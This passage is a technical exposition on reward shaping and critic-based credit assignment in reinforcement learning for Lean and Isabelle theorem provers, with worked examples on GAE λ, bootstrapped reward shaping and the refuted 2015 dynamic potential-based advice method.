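Suppose γ = 1 and the prover starts with induction half the time and contradiction the other half. Induction succeeds with probability 0.3 and contradiction with probability 0.7, so the theorem's value is 0.5, and the advantage is −0.2 for induction and +0.2 for contradiction. The critic's estimate is correct for every state except the one after induction, where it is 0.9 instead of 0.3.

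An attempt by induction takes three tactics. The first, induction, moves the critic's score from 0.5 to 0.9, giving an error of +0.4. The second leads to a state that the critic correctly scores at 0.3, giving an error of −0.6. The third either completes the proof, giving an error of +0.7, or fails, giving an error of −0.3. The table shows the resulting advantage estimates for induction.

| λ | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails | Average |
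|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.95 | +0.46 | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | +0.28 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

The estimate for induction averages 0.4 − 0.6λ, which equals the true advantage only at λ = 1. The estimate for contradiction averages +0.2 at every λ because the critic scores its states correctly. When λ is below one third, induction has the higher average estimate, so the update makes it more likely even though it succeeds less than half as often as contradiction. At λ = 0.95 the bias is only 0.03.

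The table also shows why a designer might still accept some bias. At λ = 0, the estimate is wrong but has no noise. At λ = 1, it is +0.5 or −0.5 depending on how the attempt turns out, so the prover needs many attempts to find the average of −0.2.

The second tactic's estimate has an error of −0.6 because of the critic's mistake, not because of a fault in the tactic. This error is harmless because the critic's value serves as a baseline here, and any other tactic in the overrated state would have the same 0.9 subtracted from its estimate. The mistake is harmful in the first tactic's estimate, which uses the same value as a forecast.

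### Long outputs and the choice of λ

Each step in this example is a tactic, but when a language model writes a proof, training usually treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a step, and an output may have thousands. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's version of PPO for such long outputs. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the training signal for earlier tokens comes almost entirely from the critic's scores.

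VAPO trains the critic at λ = 1, on actual returns, so the critic does not learn from its own later estimates. For the policy, it sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the length of the output and α is 0.05. An output of 10,000 tokens gets λ = 0.998, so the weight of the final reward halves about every 350 tokens back from the end, instead of every 14. Even so, that weight is only about two billionths at the first token. For most of such an output, the model in effect learns from differences in the critic's estimates, which act as a potential.

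The critic's accuracy therefore matters a great deal. With a 32-billion-parameter model, VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, a contest with numerical answers. It scored 45 without the length-dependent λ, 33 without separate values of λ for the critic and the policy, and 11 without pretraining the critic. Ordinary PPO scored 5, and DAPO, which has no critic, scored 50. These results are for informal mathematics and may not carry over to proofs in Lean.

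Designers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and tends to score unfinished ones too low. VAPO corrects this mismatch by pretraining the critic on the returns of a fixed policy before training the policy.

### Paying for the same critic twice

Suppose a designer now adds an explicit shaping reward, using a frozen potential Φ. The prover's future reward from a state changes from V to V − Φ, so the baseline should change as well. The one-step error becomes

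r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)].

The Φ terms cancel, leaving the original δ. If Φ is a copy of V, the adapted baseline is 0 everywhere, and the shaping reward provides the terms in δ that previously came from the baseline.

If the baseline does not adapt, δ includes the change in the critic's score twice. Let r = 0 and γ = 1, and suppose a tactic raises the critic's score from 0.5 to 0.7. The shaping reward is 0.2 and the change in the baseline adds another 0.2, so δ is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

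At λ = 1 this leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the errors telescope to the return minus 2V(s), and 2V(s) is still a valid baseline, though usually a noisier one. At lower values of λ, double counting can reverse the ranking of two tactics even when the critic is exact.

Suppose a state has a value of 0.8, and one tactic completes the proof while another leads to a state worth 0.9. At λ = 0, the correct errors are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for finishing and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for continuing. With double counting, finishing gets 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 and continuing gets +0.2. The prover would learn to put off finishing proofs, because finishing subtracts the potential twice and adds the task reward only once. If the longer route needs just one more tactic, double counting ranks the two tactics in the wrong order whenever λ is below about 0.89.

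A critic trained on the shaped returns will eventually learn V − Φ, so this problem is temporary if the potential stays fixed. Each time the designer copies new critic weights into the potential, the baseline has to adapt again. Subtracting Φ from the baseline in the code avoids this delay. Value-based learners that shape with their own current estimate are a separate case because they have no second network to act as the baseline.

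### When a second critic adds information

By the same cancellation, no potential can change δ once the baseline is exact, however informative the potential is. A separate critic can help only while the baseline is inaccurate, but in theorem proving the baseline is inaccurate most of the time.

Suppose a new prover's baseline outputs 0 everywhere, and a critic frozen after an earlier training run lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.1 when a tactic makes a goal hopeless. If the frozen critic is the potential, δ for that step is −0.4 on the first attempt, and the baseline has to learn only the correction to the frozen critic's score. Without the potential, δ would be 0 and the prover would learn nothing from the step.

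Starting the baseline from the frozen critic's weights would give the same first error, much as Wiewiora's result for tables would predict. This is also simpler than using a separate potential, so the separate potential needs further justification. The older critic may be a much larger network, or may use inputs that the baseline lacks. Further training might also erase what the older critic learned about rare kinds of goals.

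A critic trained to predict something other than the prover's return needs more care. AlphaProof's value head estimates the number of tactics remaining, so its output is a poor baseline for a prover that earns 1 for a proof. That output can still serve as a potential, because the baseline can learn to correct for it. Until it does, the baseline's errors bias the gradient at any λ below 1, and VAPO's collapse without pretraining suggests that a prover may not recover from a bad start.

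Provers that use GRPO have no critic, and adding a shaping reward to GRPO's basic form has no effect. Basic GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, based on the total reward. All the attempts in a group start from the same theorem, so shaping changes every total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's average removes it.

Shaping rewards have an effect only if training credits them to individual tactics. If each tactic gets all the rewards from that point to the end, the Φ terms add up to −Φ(s_t), which is a critic baseline at λ = 1. If each tactic gets only its own shaping reward, the critic's errors affect the prover as they would at λ = 0. The invariance theorem does not cover the second scheme, because it assumes that the learner maximises the total reward.

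Kim and Yun use the second scheme, but with fixed scores based on Lean's error messages instead of a critic. When they instead gave each tactic the sum of the scores that followed, training was less stable and the model solved 57.5% of MiniF2F with 64 attempts per problem, compared with 59.2% for the main method. They attribute the instability to not having a value function to reduce the noise.

For any single attempt, some potential has differences equal to the tactic scores. Kim and Yun show this to support reading the scores as a potential, but it is true of any sequence of rewards. The potential would have to start at −10 for a successful attempt with ten tactics, and at +0.55 for a failed attempt with nine accepted tactics and an error on the tenth. Both attempts begin at the same theorem, so no single function of the state can have both starting values.

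### How recent Lean and Isabelle provers use critics

ByteDance's provers use a learned value baseline in policy training. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) and its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), build on VAPO, and their main reward comes from Lean. *Seed-Prover* receives a reward of 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise, with a formatting penalty that encourages it to state lemmas before the main theorem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* receives 1 for a proof and −1 otherwise.

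The first writes whole proofs and the second submits one lemma at a time, so neither is a tactic policy in the sense used so far. The second can also search Lean's library or run Python, and is limited to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens. Over more than 1,000 training steps, *Seed-Prover 1.5* went from solving about 50% of its training problems to nearly 90%, while its average output fell from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000 and its tool calls from about 15 to 10. On PutnamBench, a set of 660 university-level competition problems, the trained prover alone solved 359. A larger system, which adds a natural-language prover and a model that breaks proofs into lemmas, solved 580.

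These figures are for the whole training method, so they do not isolate the critic's contribution, which could be large. With VAPO's α of 0.05 and outputs of 17,000 tokens, the weight of the final reward would fall by a factor of about seven from each tool call to the one before it. Credit for the early lemmas would then come mostly from changes in the critic's score.

The same group had less success with a critic for its geometry engine. *Seed-Prover* trained a value model to predict the number of steps remaining, then dropped it because the model's large errors could make extensive searches worse. That critic was used to guide search, not to train a policy, but errors of that size would also bias a policy gradient at low λ.

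Other systems mostly do not use the critic to update the policy. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) observes that the components of theorem-proving systems often act as scorers or rerankers, and that designers do not usually train the whole pipeline as a single policy. *NanoProof* (2026) follows AlphaProof's search closely, with a critic that predicts the depth of the remaining proof. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) learns action values from logged Isabelle searches and uses them to rerank candidate steps. It rewards completing a proof or reducing the number of subgoals.

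*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures the critic's effect on search in a trained prover of the AlphaProof type. The 1.7-billion-parameter model learns its policy by imitating verified proofs, so the critic influences the policy only through the search that finds those proofs. The final system solved 195 of the 244 MiniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each. With every predicted value set to 0, it solved 193, and its proofs of the problems that both versions solved averaged 17.4 tactics instead of 16.5. The test removed the critic only after training, so it does not show how much the critic helped the policy learn.

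Wang and colleagues also found that their model increasingly combined several operations into one tactic, which lowers the tactic count without reducing the work. During reinforcement learning, the share of tactics that used Lean's `<;>`, which applies a second tactic to every goal the first one leaves, rose from 2.9% to 23.9%. A shaping reward from this critic would not discourage combining operations, because the penalty for each tactic is part of the task reward.

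Several other provers reward progress without a learned critic. *HybridProver* (2025) uses GRPO with 16 sampled Isabelle proofs per theorem, rewarding verified proofs and penalizing undesirable patterns. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) comes closer to shaping. It applies GRPO to single Lean tactics, penalizing invalid tactics, rewarding applicable ones, and adding a term based on the number of goals left. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* gives a bonus for reducing the number of goals only when the whole proof succeeds.

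A search for Lean and Isabelle provers from 2025 and 2026 found none that uses the change in a learned critic's score as a separate reward. The search did not cover every system, so an example may exist.

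## Bootstrapped Reward Shaping: the learner's own value estimate as the potential

PPO has a baseline, so a shaping reward built from the same critic either cancels or counts twice. A value-based learner such as Q-learning has no separate baseline, and it can use its own value estimates as the potential.

### The optimal value function as the ideal potential

The ideal potential, as Ng and colleagues suggested, is the optimal value function V*, but a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task.

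In some tasks, a rough formula can approximate V*. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which every move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. Reaching a goal d squares away should take about d/0.8 moves, so they used −d/0.8 as the potential, and also tried half that value. Potentials like these substantially reduced learning time. A prover has no such formula, because nobody can tell from the text of a goal how far away a proof is.

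The alternative is to learn the potential during training. *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2010) did this with two value tables: a fine one that controlled the learner's actions, and a coarse one that supplied the potential. Each coarse cell covered several fine states, so a single success can provide guidance for all of them long before the fine table has filled in.

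They tested the method on a version of Mountain Car with a reward of 1 for reaching the right hill and −1 for the left. The table shows the approximate total reward, averaged over ten runs, when the unshaped learner had collected 1,500.

| Fine states | Episodes | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 1,600 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | 47,000 | 1,500 | 7,200 |

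The advantage grew with the size of the problem, which is encouraging for theorem proving, where the number of states is enormous. But someone has to choose the coarse cells, and Grześ and Kudenko warn that leaving out a relevant feature, or including irrelevant ones, can make the potential wrong or very slow to learn. The equivalent for a prover would be a small critic that takes only a few features of each goal as input, and it is not obvious which features to use.

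Their algorithm predates the 2012 theorem and does not quite meet its conditions. When the learner leaves a coarse cell, the program first updates that cell's value and then subtracts the updated value, although it added the old value on arrival. This is harmless if every step enters a new cell and both tables receive the same reward. The shaped reward is then exactly 0.9 times the correctly paired one (the coarse table's learning rate was 0.1), and multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. When the learner spends several steps in a cell, the factor applies only to some steps and the values no longer cancel exactly.

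Grześ and Kudenko also built a potential for R-max, a learner that builds a model of its environment and plans with it. The potential was the value function of a second, optimistic model, which at first assumed that the maze had no walls. Even without revision, this potential worked as well as a handmade one based on straight-line distance. Revising the optimistic model with experience worked better. The lack of discounting in the maze caused no difficulty because the potential came from a separate model and stayed fixed while the learner planned.

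### Shaping with the current estimate

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, dispense with the second table. Their potential is

Φ(s) = ηV(s),

where V(s) is the learner's current estimate of the best value available in state s, and η is a constant that sets the strength of the shaping. The method needs no extra training or data, and in existing code it changes a single line.

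The potential changes whenever the learner updates its estimates, rather than at every step of an attempt as in Devlin and Kudenko's construction. They prove that shaping preserves the order of policies, but not that the learner will converge. Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for a learner that stores its values in a table, provided that η is small enough.

Without shaping, an exact update (a "backup") replaces the estimate for action a in state s with r + γV(s′), averaged over the possible next states s′. Adding the shaping reward γηV(s′) − ηV(s) gives

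new Q(s, a) = r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s′).

The proof asks what this update does to two different tables. Suppose that no entry in one table differs from the matching entry in the other by more than d. The best values V(s) then also differ by at most d. After the update, the terms in V(s) differ by at most |η|d and the terms in V(s′) by at most γ|1 + η|d. The rewards are the same for both tables, so no entry can now differ by more than

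(|η| + γ|1 + η|)d.

If the factor in brackets is below 1, every update brings the tables closer together. Such an update is called a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads from any starting table to the same final one. The factor is below 1 exactly when

−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.8, for example, η must be below 0.11.

This proof establishes convergence but gives no reason to expect shaping to speed it up. The contraction factor is γ at η = 0 and larger at every other η. With γ = 0.8 and η = 0.1 it is 0.98, so the guaranteed rate of convergence is much slower with shaping than without.

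### The limiting values and a misprint

In the final table, applying the update changes nothing. Taking the best action on both sides and moving ηV(s) to the left gives

(1 + η)V(s) = max over actions of [r + γ(1 + η)V(s′)].

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with (1 + η)V in place of V. Its solution is the unshaped optimal value, which Adamczyk and colleagues call V₀, so the limits are

V = V₀/(1 + η) and Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) − ηV₀(s)/(1 + η).

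As with a fixed potential, the amount subtracted is the same for every action in a state, so a learner that takes the highest-valued action follows an optimal policy.

The limiting potential is η times the limiting value, or ηV₀/(1 + η). The theorem statement in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* gives it as V₀/(1 + η), but the paper's proof ends with the correct expression. At η = 0, where there is no shaping, the incorrect formula gives a potential of V₀ instead of zero. The same formula appears in a later remark about initial values.

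As η grows, the correct expression approaches V₀, the ideal potential that Ng and colleagues suggested. But at the upper limit of the proven range for η, the potential is only (1 − γ)/2 of the optimal value.

| γ | Upper limit on η | Limiting potential at that η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.111 | 10% of V₀ |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 5% of V₀ |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.5% of V₀ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The allowed range for negative η is much wider, extending down to −1, but negative values reverse the potential and penalize the learner for reaching states with high estimated value.

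### An old numerical method in a new form

The bound on η matches an older result about computing values. If we write W for (1 + η)V, the shaped update becomes

new W = W + (1 + η)(ordinary backup of W − W).

The ordinary method moves each estimate all the way to its backup. Bootstrapped reward shaping moves it 1 + η times as far, so it overshoots when η is positive and stops short when η is negative. This technique is called relaxation and dates from the 1970s. *A First-Order Approach To Accelerated Value Iteration* (2019) proves that it converges for any step size between 0 and 2/(1 + γ). Subtracting 1 from both ends gives the range that Adamczyk and colleagues found for η.

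Overshooting can speed up convergence. *Successive Over Relaxation Q-Learning* (2019) proves that step sizes above 1, up to a task-dependent limit, give a smaller contraction factor than γ. The gain relies on actions that sometimes leave the state unchanged, because the state's new estimate then depends partly on its old one. A useful Lean tactic always changes the proof state, so a prover can't count on this gain.

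Adamczyk and colleagues derive a similar equivalence for TD(0), the simplest method for learning state values from experience. After each step, TD(0) moves V(s) by a fraction α of the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). With the shaping reward, the error is

r + (1 + η)[γV(s′) − V(s)].

The updates match those of an unshaped learner with a learning rate of α(1 + η) and rewards divided by 1 + η. At α = 0.1 and η = 2, the learning rate is 0.3 and the rewards are one third as large. Shaping therefore gives this learner nothing beyond what it could get from changing its learning rate and reward scale.

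For learners that estimate action values, the equivalence has an extra term that depends on the advantage of the chosen action. Adamczyk and colleagues describe it as regularization of the squared advantage, but the term has a positive sign in the update and makes the squared advantage larger, whereas regularization normally shrinks the quantity it applies to. Suppose two tactics in a state have true values of 0.8 and 0.6. With η = 2, shaping takes them to limiting values of about 0.27 and 0.07, so the values fall but the gap stays at 0.2. Dividing the rewards by 3 would have given 0.27 and 0.20, with a gap of only 0.07. Shaping thus makes the differences between actions larger relative to their values, which might help a neural network rank the actions.

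Adamczyk and colleagues prove by contradiction that the method is not equivalent to shaping with a fixed potential. If some fixed potential Ψ produced the same updates, comparing two successive updates would show that Ψ equals η times the current value estimate. But that estimate changes with each update, so Ψ could not be fixed. The mismatch is proportional to the latest change in the estimates and disappears only when learning has finished.

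### Results in a gridworld and on Atari games

In their first experiment, Adamczyk and colleagues applied exact backups in a 7-by-7 grid with sparse rewards and γ = 0.8. They counted the updates needed until the table changed by less than one millionth. The count kept falling as η rose past the proven limit of 0.11. It was lowest at roughly three times that limit, where it was about 20% below the count without shaping.

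A likely reason is that the proof assumes the worst case, in which the errors in V(s) and V(s′) add up. If all the estimates are too low by the same amount, the two errors partly cancel. With η = 0.33, each update multiplies the error by 0.73 instead of 0.8, so the learner needs about 28% fewer updates to reach a given accuracy.

The main experiment used DQN on 40 Atari games with γ = 0.99. Adamczyk and colleagues trained for 10 million steps per run, with five random seeds for each game and each of seven values of η from 0 to 10. The median score across games rose from about 45% of human level without shaping to about 60% with it. The best η overall was about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit of 0.005. Negative values did worse than even η = 10, although the theorem covers them.

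Shaping raised the score by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where the score more than doubled, and lowered it in six. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because Adamczyk and colleagues chose the best of the six nonzero values of η separately for each game, using the same scores they reported. If shaping had no effect and five-run averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of six settings would still beat the baseline by about 13% on average. Chance variation of that size could account for some of the smaller gains, but not for a doubled score. In the six games where shaping lowered the score, none of the six settings matched the baseline.

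All the Atari runs also used the same learning rate, 0.0001. Since shaping partly acts like a higher learning rate, ordinary DQN might have achieved some of the improvement with different settings. A baseline with three times the learning rate and one third of the reward would help separate the two effects.

Results on continuous control were mixed. Shaping clearly helped TD3, which trains a policy alongside its value estimates, to balance a pendulum, and a wide range of η values worked. The gain on a simulated hopping robot may have been noise, and there was no significant gain on a simulated humanoid.

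### Why values of η beyond the bound can work

The bound describes exact backups, but DQN changes its estimates gradually. In a state whose only tactic completes the proof for a reward of 1, an exact backup with η = 2 sets V to 1 − 2V. Starting from 0, the estimate goes to 1, −1, 3, −5 and keeps growing in magnitude, alternating in sign. A learner that moves only a tenth of the way to each new target adds 0.1(1 − 3V) to V at each step. Its estimate goes to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.22, and settles at one third, the correct limit.

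For TD(0), this follows from the equivalence. The effective learning rate is α(1 + η), so repeating the contraction argument for TD(0)'s average updates puts the limit on α(1 + η) instead of 1 + η. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, any η up to about 9 satisfies this limit. This removes the apparent conflict between the theorem and the experiments, though it doesn't prove that DQN converges at η = 2, since DQN uses a neural network.

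The same example may explain why Adamczyk and colleagues got far better performance when they used DQN's online network as the potential instead of its target network. DQN trains the online network continually and copies it to the target network every 1,000 steps. The researchers had expected the slower target network to make a more stable potential, but that potential stays frozen between refreshes. If the online network gets close to its targets in that time, each refresh acts like an exact backup, and at η = 2 the estimates can swing as they did above. A potential taken from the online network moves along with the estimate and corrects it.

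Bahrpeyma instead suggests using the target copy and updating the potential less often as practical safeguards, but notes that these are not established solutions. For Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, the evidence favours the online copy. Bahrpeyma also classes both this method and Grześ and Kudenko's as preserving optimal policies exactly. For Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, that classification depends on the tabular theorem, so it holds only within the proven range of η.

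### What the bound means for proof search

Neither HyperTree Proof Search nor AlphaProof learns its policy this way, so applying the method to proving requires a hypothetical prover that chooses tactics by their learned values. With γ = 0.99, the theorem would limit η to 0.005. A tactic that raised the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 would then earn a shaping reward of about 0.001, too small to make much difference. A designer who wanted noticeable shaping would have to set η above the range the theorem covers.

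Many provers don't discount (γ = 1), and the contraction argument then fails for every η. The contraction factor is 1 for η between −1 and 0, and 1 + 2η for positive η. But the factor is also 1 without shaping, and ordinary backups can still reach the right values, so the missing guarantee doesn't show that shaping fails.

Bootstrapped reward shaping can fail, however. Suppose a goal has two tactics, one that completes the proof for a reward of 1 and one that leaves the goal unchanged. All estimates start at 0, γ = 1 and η = 0.5. The first exact backup gives the finishing tactic a value of 1 and the useless one 0. The second gives the finishing tactic 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the useless one −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. The best value is still 1, so every later backup gives the same result, and the prover prefers the useless tactic forever. Any positive η has this effect. Without shaping, the two tactics would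 tie at 1, because delayed rewards are not discounted when γ = 1.

With γ = 0.99, the prover would prefer the useless tactic for 27 backups and then switch permanently to the finishing one. A penalty of 1 per tactic, as in AlphaProof, also prevents the trap in this example, because the useless tactic then loses value with each backup.

Another remedy is to make the number of remaining tactics part of the state. A useless tactic then leads to a state with one fewer tactic left, so no state's inflated value can sustain itself. Exact backups now converge for any η between −1 and 1, even at γ = 1. In a state with one tactic left, each backup multiplies the error by −η, so the error shrinks to zero. Once those values have converged, the same argument applies to states with two tactics left, and so on back to the theorem.

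The estimates can still become far too large before they converge. If the shortest proof takes 30 tactics and η = 0.5, the first nonzero estimate to reach the theorem is 1.5²⁹, or about 128,000, while the correct limit is 0.67. A neural network would probably not recover from training on such numbers. Without shaping, the first nonzero estimate to reach the theorem would be exactly 1, so for exact backups in a prover with a clock, shaping only makes the estimates worse.

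Small learning rates avoid these swings. Suppose TD(0) evaluates a fixed policy whose attempts always end, and α(1 + η) is at most 1. If the estimates are rescaled by 1 + η, each update is, on average, a weighted average of the old estimate and its target, so the estimates can't diverge, even at γ = 1. A prover with a learning rate of 0.1 could use η = 2 and meet this condition. Experiments are needed to test whether a prover would remain stable if it used a neural network and also learned which tactics to choose. The Atari results are only weak evidence that it would, because they used γ = 0.99 and Atari games differ from proofs.

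Other proofs cover undiscounted problems, but they support a negative η, which would penalize a prover for progress. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) shows that damped backups, which move only part of the way to the target and also scale the result down, reach the optimal values from any start whenever those values are finite. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves convergence rates for moving halfway to the target, which corresponds to η = −0.5, in tasks where the goal is the best average reward per step.

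Even a stable version would do little for a prover that has not yet found a proof. If all estimates start at 0 and the only reward is for a finished proof, every shaping reward is also 0 until the first success. After that, the shaping reward can only reflect what the prover has learned from its own proofs. Grześ and Kudenko's coarse table also provides no guidance before a first success, but can then guide the learner in related states it has never visited. A neural network generalizes in a similar way, so its estimates may help with new theorems that resemble solved ones. For theorems unlike any the prover has solved, the potential has to come from another source, such as human advice.

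## Dynamic potential-based advice: an invariance claim that failed

Human advice about a proof is usually about tactics, such as "try induction here" or "don't unfold that definition yet". Some learned critics also score tactics. For example, the scorers and rerankers in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* estimate whether a tactic will lead to a proof from a given proof state. Such a critic supplies a potential Φ(s, a) instead of Φ(s), and the dependence on the tactic a changes what a prover must do to keep its optimal policy. A 2015 method for turning any advice into this kind of potential was wrongly claimed to guarantee policy invariance, and one of its inventors later helped refute the claim.

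### Potentials that depend on the tactic

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potential-based shaping to scores for states and actions together. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the tactic that the prover applies next. The program therefore can't compute the reward for one tactic until the prover has chosen another.

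The scores in the middle of an attempt still cancel. With a potential of 0 at the end, the shaping rewards from state s onward sum to −Φ(s, a), so

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

A state potential subtracts the same number from every tactic's value. This potential subtracts more from the tactics that the critic scores highly, because shaping adds a tactic's potential to the reward for the previous step and subtracts it from the reward for the tactic itself. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan correct this by adding the potential back when choosing a tactic, taking the one with the highest Q_shaped + Φ.

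Suppose γ = 1 and the goal is a formula for the sum of the first n numbers. The prover finds a proof 80% of the time after `induction n` and 50% of the time after `simp`, which rewrites the goal using known lemmas. A critic scores `induction n` 0.7 and `simp` 0.2.

| | `induction n` | `simp` |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Critic's score for the tactic | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Shaped value | 0.1 | 0.3 |
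| Shaped value with the score added back | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shaped value if Φ is 0.7 for the whole state | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The critic ranks the tactics correctly, but the worse one has the higher shaped value. This happens whenever the critic overestimates the gap between the better tactic and the worse one, which here is 0.5 by the critic's scores but actually 0.3. An exact critic would make both shaped values 0, which would give the prover no reason to choose between them. A critic that swapped the two scores would favor the better tactic, `induction n`, even more strongly, with shaped values of 0.6 for it and −0.2 for the other.

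If the potential is fixed, the learner keeps the benefit of the critic's knowledge when the potential is added back. Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, updates each estimate using the value of the action the learner actually takes next. For Sarsa, the algebra behind Wiewiora's equivalence for states also shows that the corrected values Q_shaped + Φ change exactly as an unshaped learner's values would if its table started with Φ(s, a) added. The prover in the example would start with estimates of 0.7 and 0.2, try induction first, and correct both numbers with experience.

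A prover trained by policy gradient usually has no table of action values to correct. At λ = 1, its weight for a tactic would be the ordinary return minus Φ(s, a). Unlike a baseline, Φ(s, a) depends on the tactic, so training would make highly scored tactics less likely. Adding Φ(s, a) back to the weight removes this bias but also restores the unshaped return exactly, so the shaping has no effect.

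### The 2015 method

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, began with the difficulty of turning an expert's advice into a potential. Suppose an expert wants to encourage one action in one state, and sets Φ(s, a) = 1 there and 0 everywhere else. At γ = 1, the shaping reward for taking that action is 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages it. To avoid this, the expert would have to choose suitable potentials for whatever comes next, which takes some knowledge of how the task unfolds. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the expert to state the extra reward directly, as any function R†(s, a), with the program finding a potential whose differences reproduce it.

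Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, keeps a second value table Φ beside the learner's own. This table learns from the negated advice. After each step, the program moves Φ(s, a) a fraction of the way towards

−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Once the table has converged, Φ(s, a) equals this target on average. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a) on average, so the shaping reward reproduces the expert's advice. The entry Φ(s, a) is then the negative of the discounted sum of advice from (s, a) onward.

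Harutyunyan and colleagues based the invariance claim on the telescoping sum, from which they derived that shaping lowers the optimal action values by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of learning. If the table starts at 0, no correction is needed, and the learner can take the action with the highest shaped value.

The experiments seemed to support this. In a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start and γ = 0.99, the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. A learner that received the advice as plain extra reward got worse with time because it found a rewarding cycle. Alternating right and left forever earns 1 on every second move, for a discounted total of about 50, while going straight to a goal worth 1 earns roughly 33. The learner with dynamic advice avoided this cycle over 100 episodes and found the goal sooner than one without advice.

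They also used a cart-pole task, with advice to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. With γ tuned for each method, dynamic advice kept the pole up for an average of 9,181 steps out of a possible 10,000. Plain extra reward averaged 6,821 steps and no advice 3,122. Another variant, which used the advice itself as Φ(s, a), averaged 66 steps at γ = 0.8, far fewer than with no advice. This is what one would expect if its potential discouraged the pushes the expert recommended.

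The advice was sensible in both tasks. A test of invariance also needs bad advice, since good advice and the task reward mostly favour the same actions.

### The faulty step

The method cannot guarantee both that its shaping reward equals an arbitrary R† on average and that the optimal policy stays the same. If the first holds, the learner in effect maximises the task reward plus R†, and the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell implies that adding an arbitrary reward can change the optimal policy.

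Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, located the mistake. Harutyunyan was a co-author, and a journal version followed in 2022. The 2015 derivation adds up the rewards from time 0, which leaves −Φ₀(s, a). That is correct only for the first state and action that the learner ever visits. For a decision at time t the sum starts at t, and what remains is the potential at that moment:

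Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

By then, training on the advice has moved the table's entries away from 0. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials also uses a Φ_t, but theirs depends only on the state and so affects every action equally.

The learned potential Φ_t approaches the negative of the future advice, so the shaped value approaches the true value plus that advice. Adding the advice directly to the reward would give the same result. If an expert mistakenly offers 0.4 for `simp` in the example above and nothing for any other tactic, the potential for `simp` goes to −0.4 and its shaped value rises to 0.9, above the 0.8 for `induction n`. By the same argument, the learner in the 20-by-20 grid should eventually have preferred the cycle, so 100 episodes may have been too few to expose the problem.

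Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure in a four-square grid. The learner received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, γ was 0.3, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. A bad expert gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. Both tables started at 0, as the 2015 claim required. Averaged over 50 runs, the learner with dynamic advice did not converge to the optimal policy, although an ordinary Sarsa learner did. Raising the initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not change this outcome.

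The result arises because cycling is worth slightly more than finishing, even with such heavy discounting. From a square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1. Stepping away and coming back forever earns the expert's reward on every second move, which is worth 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10.

### Why the correction removes the help

The obvious repair is to choose actions by Q_shaped + Φ_t, using the current potential. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this restores invariance, and in the small grid the corrected learner found the best route despite the bad expert. But with a good expert, which rewarded moves towards the goal, it learned more slowly than a learner with no advice.

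When both tables have converged, adding Φ_t back to Q − Φ_t leaves Q, so the correction removes the advice as intended. This explains the lack of a benefit but not the slowdown, which comes from the period before convergence, when the potential that the learner adds back differs from the one that shaped its earlier rewards.

Suppose the expert now rightly offers 0.4 for `induction n`, whose true value is 0.8. When the prover last updated its estimate for this tactic, the potential was −0.2, so the estimate is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. The potential has since fallen to −0.3, so the corrected value is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is lower than it would be without advice. The error stays in this direction as the potential falls from 0 towards −0.4. Behboudian and colleagues likewise explain their result by noting that the latest potentials are more negative than earlier ones, which discourages the behaviour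 the expert wanted.

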